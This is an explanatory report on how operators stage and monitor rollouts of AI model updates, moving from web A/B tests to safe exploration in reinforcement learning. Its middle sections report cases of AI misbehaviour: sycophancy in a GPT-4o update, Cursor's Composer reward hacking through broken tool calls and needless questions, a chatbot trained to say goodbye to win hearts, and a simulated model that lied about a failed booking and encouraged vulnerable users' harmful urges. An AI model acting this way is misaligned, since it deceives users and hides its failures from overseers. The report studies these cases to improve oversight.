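Averages can miss the problems that matter most to users. At Netflix, a film might start equally fast on average under the old and new software while a few viewers wait much longer under the new one. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. For every possible delay, their method estimates the share of viewers who wait no longer than that, and draws a band around the estimate that holds at all times. With n measurements, the band extends

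0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α))/n]

above and below the estimated share, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The system raises an alarm when the bands for the old and new versions separate in the harmful direction at any delay.

A test that stops only when it finds a problem would run forever on a harmless change, so the developer also sets a tolerance and ends the test when the bands show that any remaining difference is smaller than that. The developer can then work out in advance the most data the test could need. Without such a rule, an operator may treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety when the test may have too little data.

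The researchers describe two real releases. In one, a change slowed the start of playback, raising the median viewer's delay by between 11 and 255 milliseconds, and the system detected this after about 65 seconds. In the other, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything, and the system detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. The researchers chose to describe these two successes, and they do not report how many faults the system missed or how often it raised false alarms in daily use.

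A very large number of Netflix viewers press play, and the faults affected many of them. Harmful replies are much harder to detect this way because the band is as wide for rare events as for common ones. With 6,000 graded conversations in each group, the bands separate only if the two groups' shares differ by about 7 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1.0% would take about 1.3 million conversations in each group.

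For counts of errors, Netflix instead compares the times between successive errors. This would lower the requirement to about 74,000, still far more than the 6,000 for Lindon and Malek's test. The Netflix researchers suggest a count-based test as an alternative for events that arrive slowly. The assistant's operator could use the band method for response times and the count-based test for harmful replies.

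### Choosing the next stage

A monitoring test shows the operator when to stop, but not how far to widen exposure when there is no alarm. Companies often set the schedule for widening exposure in advance. Uber's engineers call this a time-based rule and recommend it as a starting point because it is simple and transparent. The rule may widen exposure too fast when the data are unclear, or too slowly when they are clear.

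LinkedIn's SQR adjusts the exposure to the measured effect. Xu and colleagues define the risk of raising exposure to q as

R(q) = |δ| × r × q,

where δ is the relative change in a measure among the people affected and r is the share of users the change affects. The owners of each measure set a tolerance, which is the most that any experiment may move the overall figure in a day. The software then recommends the largest of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% whose risk is within the tolerance.

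Suppose the tolerance for the assistant's harmful rate is 5%, and a setting of 0.55 raises the rate from 0.5% to 0.7%, an increase of 40%. The rule allows exposure up to 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%, so it recommends 10%. But if the setting raised the rate to 2.5%, an increase of 400%, the rule would still allow 1% exposure, even though the people in that group would face two and a half times the limit. To prevent this, SQR sets floors for r and q. If the floor for q is 5%, the rule treats a 1% stage as a 5% stage and rejects the change. An operator whose limit applies to every group should check it separately.

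SQR uses a sequential test to decide whether a change's risk is within tolerance. Under LinkedIn's settings, a change that exceeds the tolerance has up to a 20% chance of passing, while an acceptable one has at most a 1% chance of failing. If the test is still undecided after seven days, the software recommends widening. LinkedIn chose these settings, which favour speed, because it can identify and stop bad experiments quickly. When the risk is harmful replies, the operator should swap the two error rates and treat an undecided result as a reason to wait.

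The software also combines over a hundred measures. It widens exposure if no measure fails and at least 80% pass, so the harmful rate could be among the up to 20% still undecided. Widening should instead require every safety measure to pass.

Xu's team replayed the rule on 484 past experiments. After one day at 5% exposure, it recommended widening 58% of them, and it would have given the same advice after a week in every case. Over the stages up to 50% exposure, it stopped 29% of the experiments and moved the others through in about half the time LinkedIn's staff had taken. The rule was fast and consistent, but the researchers couldn't check whether its decisions were right because they had no independent record of which experiments were harmful.

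Uber's *risk-based* rule limits the total loss. The operator chooses a loss C and a probability R, and the rule finds the largest number of people N for which

Pr(N × δ ≥ C) ≤ R,

where δ is now the harm per person, estimated from the data so far and a prior guess. Suppose the assistant has spent one day at 5% exposure. Graders found harmful rates of 0.7% in the new group and 0.5% in the baseline group, with 10,000 graded conversations in each. The difference is 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.11. If C is the harm budget of 1,000 replies, R is 10% and the prior guess carries little weight, the new version can send 294,000 replies in total. It has already sent 50,000, so the next day's exposure can be 24%. With R at 1%, it would be 17%.

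The rule's printed formula for converting the number of people into a percentage has its minimum and maximum swapped. Taken literally, it would give at least 50% exposure at every stage, but according to the text, exposure should never exceed 50%. The text also requires that exposure never fall unless the operator reverts the change. This is questionable for a safety limit, because the operator should reduce exposure if new data show that it is too high.

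Zhao's team compared their rules on a week of real data from a harmless feature. They split the data at random 200 times and added an artificial change averaging 5% to one group. The *power-based* rule in the table chooses an exposure that gives enough data to detect a change of a given size. The two fixed schedules differ only in their second stage, which is 5% in the slow one and 10% in the fast one.

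| Rule | Average time to detect the change | Average time to full rollout without a change | Runs that exceeded the loss tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, slow | 58 hours | 67 hours | 12% |
| Fixed schedule, fast | 52 hours | 63 hours | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 hours | 60 hours | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 hours | 52 hours | 12% |

The risk-based rule was the fastest and exceeded the loss tolerance as often as the slow schedule did. In a second test, on simulated data, the slow schedule exceeded the tolerance in 5% of runs and the risk-based rule in about 10%, the level it was set to allow. The rule's advantage is that the operator can choose the risk, and the rollout goes as fast as that choice allows.

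Uber's rule applies the probability R afresh at each stage. If the chance of overspending is 10% at each of five stages, the total chance could be as high as 41%. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, limit the total instead. If the chance of exhausting the budget at stage t, given that some remains, is at most Δₜ, then the chance of getting through every stage without exhausting it is at least

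(1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)…(1 − Δ_T).

An operator with a tolerance of 5% for the whole rollout can therefore allow about 1% at each of five stages.

At each stage, their algorithm compares users of the new version with the control group to estimate how much of the budget the change has already used. It then chooses the largest group that keeps the risk within that stage's allowance. When little is known about a change, the first group is small. In their simulations, with 500 users per stage and a budget of 500, the first group is about 13 people.

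The operator can also hold back part of the budget for later stages. In simulations of a feature that started out harmful and gradually improved, this made the rollout faster, because more of the budget remained when the feature became beneficial.

Li and colleagues simulated ten-stage rollouts 5,000 times for each of five kinds of outcome, accepting a 5% risk of running out of budget. For four kinds, the budget ran out in about 1.2% of runs. When the feature became more harmful at every stage, the algorithm failed to keep the risk within 5%, because it predicted each stage from the milder harm of earlier ones. Its recommendations for a real six-stage rollout at LinkedIn were roughly similar to what the company's staff had chosen, but Li and colleagues had to simulate the individual users' data for this comparison.

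| Rule | What it limits | Main assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQR | Daily change in the overall figure | The operator can quickly stop a bad change that passes the test | Replay of 484 past experiments |
| Uber's risk-based rule | Chance of exceeding a loss, at each stage | The prior guess is reasonable, and later stages resemble earlier ones | Simulated data, and real data with an artificial change |
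| Li and colleagues | Chance of exceeding a loss, over the whole rollout | Users don't affect one another, and the harm does not grow | Simulations, one based on a real rollout |

A loss budget also affects tests of several new versions at once, because a bad version can end the test before the operator has found the best one. *A/B Tests Under a Safety Budget*, slides for a talk by Si, Blanchet and colleagues (2022), shows that if all versions are equally noisy, the best one should receive at least as much traffic as it would without a budget. The operator does not know at the start which version is best, so this is a reason to move traffic towards the version that is doing best as results come in.

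For this assistant, a sensible combination is to set the total loss with Li's method, check every group against the 1.0% limit, and run the count-based test throughout. These rules don't determine whether full exposure is acceptable. At a harmful rate of 0.7%, full exposure permanently adds 2,000 harmful replies a day, twice the total allowed for the whole test. The operator has to decide, preferably before the first stage, whether the gain in useful answers is worth the additional harm.

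### What these rules miss in language models

Engineers designed these rules for websites and apps and tested them on measures such as playback delays and completed orders. None of the papers tests its rule on a language model, where several of the rules' assumptions are less likely to hold.

Some effects appear late. As in Li's email example, users may bring harder or riskier requests once they learn what a new version will answer. The 2023 algorithm failed on this kind of growing harm. A one-day stage is too short to detect it, and a week at 50% may also be too short.

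A holdout keeps some users on the old version for comparison after everyone else has the new one. With 5% of users in the holdout, the operator can collect 10,000 conversations a day from them. If graders check these and the same number from users of the new version, measuring the difference in harm rates to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 16 days. The holdout will not reveal harms that happen outside the conversation unless somebody reports them.

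Users can also affect one another. Someone who gets complete lock-picking instructions from the new version can post them on a forum, where users of the old version will find them. The harm then reaches both groups, so comparing them understates it. Operators can reduce this spread by assigning whole companies or communities to one version, but they then get less information from the same number of users. If each company has 50 users and the correlation between colleagues' outcomes is 0.05, a company's users provide only about as much information as 14 independent users would.

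A stage with no observed harm provides little reassurance about rare harms. At 1% exposure, collecting 30,000 conversations takes 15 days. If none of them contains a case of the harm, the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, which could still mean about 100 cases a day at full exposure.

If a harm occurs once in a million replies, a week at 1% exposure has about a 7% chance of producing a case. A week at 50% has a 97% chance, but the operator will learn of the case only if graders check every reply and recognize the harm. For harms this rare, small stages mainly limit how many people are affected while the operator waits for a report. Replaying stored conversations before the first stage can cover more cases.

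Finally, a rollout can pass every test and still cause a harm that none of the tests measure. A new version might flatter its users or agree with them too readily, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update did. A grader who checks each reply for dangerous instructions may find nothing wrong, and users may rate the flattering version more highly. Expanding the rollout then makes the evidence for the change look stronger, because the measured gain becomes more precise while the harm remains unmeasured.

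## When the live measurements mislead

Every method so far relies on live measurements and can miss harms they don't capture. The danger grows when developers also train a model on the measurements, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, whether or not it helps anyone. OpenAI had the first problem with its GPT-4o update of April 2025, and Cursor, which makes a programming editor, had the second while training its coding model. Both companies published accounts of what went wrong.

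### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and started a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours.

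The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1.0 point for flattery, and each of three new signals adds 0.4 points for it. With any one of the new signals, the net reward for flattery is still −0.6 points. With all three it is +0.2 points, so training starts to encourage flattery. An operator who tested each signal separately would have approved all three.

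OpenAI's offline tests of the combined update looked good, as did a small A/B test that tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these doubts and released the update, and later called that decision wrong.

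*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a somewhat different account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Four employees said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version daily. If so, the test counted more frequent use as a success, though it may have been part of the harm.

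Even a test that looked for the most serious harm would probably have been too small to find it. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot had affected. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users in each group would include about seven such users per group. If a new version doubled the number to 14, the difference would be only about 1.5 times its standard error.

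The rollback did not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI returned to its late March version, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version was one of those updates, but the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it adopted the March version, so it had no measurements to justify treating that version as a safe baseline.

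### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

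The next major model did better on the new measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of messages. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and it does not say whether the same grader produced both the reward and the test results. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the model learning what that grader marks down.

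Tests by other researchers are therefore more informative, and they show a smaller success. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o and was less sycophantic, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The researchers also repeated an August 2025 test of GPT-5 in early October, through the developer API, and the results reversed. A measurement taken at release may be a poor guide to how the service behaves a few months later.

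Newer models have the same fault. All the models tested in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, and the researchers found no substantial trend over time. In *FIGS* (2026), a test that uses multi-turn conversations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a sycophancy failure rate of 27.4%. An instruction to prioritize accuracy cut this to 3.1%, but the rate at which the model was too cold with people who needed support rose from 0.9% to 15.5%.

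An operator who tracks only sycophancy would record that instruction as an improvement. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a related problem. Models that gave in less often to a user's false claim also tended to change their answers less often when a textbook, an expert or a tool contradicted them. A falling sycophancy score can therefore mean that a model has become more stubborn, and the operator needs a second measure to tell whether it has.

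A later episode suggests that hands-on testing works but can come too late. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, employees noticed the habit immediately when they began testing GPT-5.5, but that model had started training before anyone found the cause. The stray reward's effect persisted through several releases, though the goblins were harmless and OpenAI may have had little reason to hurry.

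The commercial pressure behind the 2025 decision continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Training on users' responses every five hours

OpenAI's update reached users as one large release. Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, continuously from its users' responses, a practice it calls real-time reinforcement learning. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, which can reproduce a computer well but not the person using it. Training on real use avoids having to simulate that person. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026:

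1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. The training program calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
3. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

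One cycle takes about five hours, which allows up to 34 update steps a week. The reason for the hurry lies in the mathematics. Write J for the average reward, R(x, a) for the reward of reply a to request x, and π(a|x) for the probability that the model gives that reply. The average reward is a sum of terms π × R, and the slope of π equals π times the slope of ln π. The slope of the average reward is therefore

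∇J = average of R(x, a) ∇ ln π(a|x),

where ∇ means the slope with respect to all the model's weights, and the average runs over replies the model actually gave. Training follows this slope, which makes rewarded replies more likely and penalized ones less likely. The formula holds only for replies from the model that the program is about to update. After each update the old replies come from a slightly different model, so Cursor needs new ones from users.

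*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward for an earlier Cursor model, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing nothing whenever p is below 25%, which is what Cursor wanted. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed far fewer.

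Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies came 10.3% faster. The gains are plausible in size, but outsiders cannot check them. Cursor gives no sample sizes, margins of error or test length. It also does not say what share of users receives each new version, or how far a version may depart from an earlier one.

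### Two ways Composer gamed its rewards

A model is *reward hacking* when training raises its measured reward without making it do what the designer wanted. Cursor describes two ways Composer did this.

Composer calls tools to do its work, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarded examples earned no reward, but training encouraged broken calls indirectly. It kept lowering the probability of real attempts at hard tasks, and since probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of other actions, including broken calls, rose.

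Discarding failures also distorts the measurement. Suppose Composer completes 90% of 800 easy tasks and 30% of 200 hard ones, or 780 of 1,000 tasks (78%). If it then avoids half the hard tasks by making broken calls, which are discarded, only 900 examples remain, and it completes 750 of them. The measured success rate rises to 83% while users get 30 fewer finished tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, but does not say how its engineers discovered it.

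The second case was harder to recognize as cheating, because asking the user a question is often right when a request is unclear. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. A quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a correction the share of replies with edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

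Cursor wanted its suggestion model to hold back when unsure, but thought Composer held back too often. No reward can show how much holding back is right unless someone has decided what users need. The reported A/B results can't show it either, because a model that made only its safest edits would probably see a larger share of them survive, and its short questions would arrive faster than finished code. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that the gains came from holding back more, but a count of completed tasks would have ruled it out.

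### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher. Real users complain because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

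This argument has some force for programming, where users can run the code and, according to Cursor, typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. But it depends on the reward capturing what users want, which is in doubt whenever a model cheats. Cursor's own cases offer the argument limited support. Cursor had discarded the examples with broken calls, so users' responses did not penalize those calls, and its engineers found the deferred edits by watching a chart.

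Meta ran a live test in which users rewarded models for cheating. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of a Llama model partly to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. They trained a second model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

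| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts (live) | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies that contained "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The aggressive version therefore learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes several times in a row. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts went up throughout, so an operator who watched only hearts would have chosen the worst version. The researchers found the goodbyes by reading replies, and they could see the loss in helpfulness from their helpfulness score. They describe the results as an increase in hearts while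 maintaining helpfulness and safety, which fits the moderate version much better than the aggressive one.

Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so a million prompts produce about 1,000. The 95% range for the moderate version's gain runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%, and even that range assumes prompts are independent, although one person may send many. Across ten earlier models, none of them trained directly on hearts, the prediction model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with live heart rates. That is good evidence for using the score to compare ordinary candidates, but it is weaker evidence about a model that has learned to raise the score.

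*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two general weaknesses in implicit feedback such as user reactions. A reply without a reaction is not necessarily a bad one, and some replies are more likely than others to draw a reaction. The paper proposes a statistical correction for both. Better estimates of what users like would still not reveal harms that users don't notice.

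The worst results come from simulations. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the tool and gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Using a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training data stopped the lying, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

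In another setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of them gave good ratings to replies that encouraged those urges. The model learned to recognize these users from their background and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model. Mixing in safety training data, even up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on those tests.

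These users were language models with instructions on how to react, and in the booking setting every one of them gave ratings that the model could exploit. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often such behaviour would arise in a real service. It does show that training can produce the behaviour unintentionally, and that feedback cannot expose a deception the user never discovers. For Composer, the most likely equivalent is code that contains a security hole but runs correctly, so the user keeps the edit and the reward goes up.

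### Checks the training cannot easily game

The operator's first protection is a measure that is not used in training. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses one while training a model to write short stories against a cheap automatic grader. The researchers regularly collect a few expert judgments. If the expert score has fallen by one standard deviation or more since the last checkpoint, they pause training and revise the grader's instructions. But even an independent measure becomes less reliable with repeated use. A company that picks 34 releases a week by the same test suite is selecting for high scores on that suite even if it never trains on it, so it should replace some of the questions regularly.

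The operator also needs to measure the rate of harmful replies separately for different groups of users. Suppose 2% of the assistant's users are vulnerable, and a new version gives them harmful replies 20% of the time while the rate for everyone else stays at 0.5%. The overall rate is 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20%, or 0.89%, which is within the 1.0% limit. But of the test group's 20,000 daily replies, 400 go to vulnerable users, and 80 of those would be harmful, compared with two at the 0.5% rate. If the operator doesn't know who is vulnerable, comparing heavy users with occasional ones is a reasonable start. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT in which the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes.

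Checking each version only against the previous one lets small losses accumulate, as with repeated updates to a policy. The expert check above would allow a fall of 0.9 standard deviations at every checkpoint. Suppose a coding model gets 34 new versions in a week, each with a task completion rate 0.1 percentage points lower than the one before, and the test suite can't detect drops smaller than one point. Every version would pass, and the last would be 3.4 points worse than the version in use at the start of the week.

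With a holdout on that old version, the operator can detect this loss. If the old version completes 80% of tasks and graders check 10,000 tasks from each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.57 points, so a gap of 3.4 points is six times the standard error. The operator should use the same grader for both groups and keep the old version ready to serve everyone. Some measurements should also come from outside the conversation. People in OpenAI's test came back more often to the flattering version, so a comparison of return rates would have favoured it. Asking both groups a few weeks later whether they acted on the assistant's advice, and how it turned out, could give a different result.

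The last check is a person who reads real conversations and can stop a release. A reviewer who reads 60 random conversations has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 5% of conversations. Changes of tone, such as flattery, goodbyes or goblins, are often at least that common among the users they affect. But a sample this size can easily miss rarer harms, and only about one of the 60 conversations would come from the vulnerable 2% of users, so reviewers should draw a separate sample from users at higher risk.

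OpenAI had such readers in April 2025, but they could only advise. Under its new rules, doubts that nobody can quantify are enough to block a release. For this to work, the people who want to release should have to answer the reviewer's objection, and a good A/B result should count as an answer only if the test measured what the reviewer is worried about. The reviewer will sometimes be wrong and delay a good update by several days, but a bad update could affect many people, since 500 million were using ChatGPT every week in April 2025.

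With a new version every five hours, nobody can read enough to approve each one. The operator can instead let automatic releases continue while the replies differ by less than a set amount from those of the last version people reviewed. When a new version reaches that limit, releases stop until someone has read a sample of its replies, and users stay on the last version that passed.

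## Safe exploration in reinforcement learning

The methods described so far all rely on being able to restore the earlier level of safety by switching back to the old setting. If the assistant's operator serves 0.60 to a test group and too many replies are harmful, switching the group back to 0.50 makes the next reply as safe as it was before the test. In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the *state*, the situation in which the program must choose its next action, and restoring an old policy does not restore an old state. For example, if a rover is stuck at the bottom of a crater, reloading its earlier software does not get it out.

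In reinforcement learning, harm depends on the state s and the action a, and so does the next state. Bounded probing is the special case in which the next state does not depend on the action and the harmful rate h(x) depends only on the setting x. The assistant fits this case only roughly, because its users adapt to it.

### Reward, cost and a budget

Researchers usually describe the general problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*. It consists of:

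- a set of states, a set of actions and a starting state, which may be random
- the probability p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s
- a reward r(s, a), which the program tries to collect, and a cost c(s, a), which it must limit
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards and costs count for less
- a budget d for the total cost

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the program got there. The program looks for the policy that

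maximizes E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce.

Suppose a program controls the cooling of a server room. The cost is 1 at every step when the room is too hot, and γ is 0.99. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a budget of 1 lets the room be too hot about 1% of the time. A policy that overheats the room throughout one run in 100, and never in the other 99, also meets the budget. If one long violation would do much more damage than many short ones, the operator also needs a limit on each run.

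The formula also doesn't specify whether the limit applies throughout training or only to the final policy, and much research requires only the latter. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) tolerate poor performance during learning but require every policy to stay within the limit, as in bounded probing.

The widely used *primal-dual* method shows how far apart these two requirements can be. It subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and after each round of training it adjusts the penalty weight:

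new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d)),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. If λ starts at zero, it rises only after the measured cost has exceeded the budget. The program has to break the limit to find out how heavily to penalize breaking it. This does no harm in a simulator, and the final policy may be perfectly safe, but the method is unsuitable for learning on a live system.

### Actions with no way back

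The following map shows the heights of four squares. A robot can step down any distance without damage but can climb only one level at a time. It can see the squares directly beside it but not those diagonal to it.

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | 3 (start) | 1 |
| South | 2 | not yet seen |

Moving east is harmless in itself, but the robot cannot climb from 1 back to 3. Its only way home is through the unseen square and then the south-west square to the start. That works if the unseen square has a height of 1 or 2; otherwise the robot is stuck. Heights 1 to 5 are equally likely, so its chance of getting home is 40%.

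Moving south first is better because the robot can always climb from height 2 back to height 3, and from the south-west square it can see the missing height. It can then choose to go east only if there is a way back.

Most exploration methods of the time assumed that the environment was *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so such traps do not exist. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) replaces this assumption with a requirement on the agent. A policy is *δ-safe* if, whenever somebody stops it, some return policy brings the agent home with probability at least δ. Novice pilots of model helicopters follow a similar rule when they stay low enough to land safely by cutting the power.

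Under this definition, safety is a property of the whole policy, because the same step can be part of a safe plan and an unsafe one. The agent must also be able to choose a return policy using what it knows. If the way back is either left or right and the wrong choice is fatal, an agent that doesn't know which is correct fails this requirement, even though one of the two would work.

Third, the agent cannot plan with an average of the possible worlds. Suppose the way home is through a door that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. Averaging the two cases gives a door that opens on half of all attempts, so at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of getting home, however often it tries.

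Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The agent plans with the average world but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. For a move that works with probability q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q). For the door this is 0.5, which cancels the 0.5 chance that the door opens, so the door adds nothing to the agent's estimate of its safety. That estimate is too low, but any policy that meets the stricter condition is still δ-safe.

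They tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data for a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the fall in the entropy (total uncertainty) of its map.

| Required chance of return | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
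| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the average world at a level of 0.98 did as badly. Caution therefore helped the rover learn more here, although a level of 0.70 accepts up to a 30% chance of losing the rover. The true risk could be higher because the published algorithm replans after every step, treats the rover's current square as its new home, and applies the level again. Small allowed risks can add up over 15,000 steps, as they do with a relative limit.

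A later simulation on Mars terrain, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), compared explorers that checked whether they could return, whether each step was safe, or both. The explorer that checked only for a way back classified every square as reachable, so it ruled nothing out. The one that checked only the safety of each step quickly reached a place with no safe path onward. The one that checked both explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

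### What each method has to know beforehand

**Limits on each update.** *Constrained policy optimization*, which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced in 2017, needs no model of the environment. The algorithm runs its current policy and estimates how much reward and cost each action leads to. It then picks the new policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the old one in KL divergence and have an estimated cost within the budget.

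The estimate relies on the states that the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit others. If κ is the cap on the KL divergence and ε is the largest average extra cost of the new policy's actions in any state, the true cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2κ) γε/(1 − γ)².

With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 14. An operator who wanted a cost of at most 1 is therefore guaranteed only a cost of at most 15, although the actual excess may be much smaller. The method also needs a starting policy that already meets the limit.

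**Filters on each action.** The *safety layer* of Dalal and colleagues (2018) makes the smallest change to the policy's proposed action that keeps the next state within a limit. It solves nearly the same problem as the filter in safe extremum seeking. Suppose a server room is at 26°C, the limit is 27°C, and each point cut from the fan speed raises the next temperature by 0.05°C. If the policy proposes a cut of 30 points, the predicted temperature is 27.5°C, so the layer reduces the cut to 20. The designer needs to know only how actions affect the next reading, which a program can learn from stored data.

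Looking one step ahead can be too little. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, give an example with two quantities. One can think of y as a temperature above normal, with a limit of 1, and z as heat that is still on its way:

next y = y/2 + z, and next z = the action.

If y = 0.5 and z = 0, taking action 1 lowers y to 0.25 at the next step. That is well within the limit, so a one-step filter allows the action. But the action also sets z to 1, so y will then rise to 0.125 + 1 = 1.125, which is over the limit, whatever the program does next.

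A *shield* avoids this by computing in advance which states allow the system to stay safe indefinitely, and blocking any action that leads out of them. In the example, it would cap the first action at 0.875, which brings y exactly to its limit two steps later. But the designer needs a model of every transition that matters to safety, because a shield cannot block a danger that the model omits.

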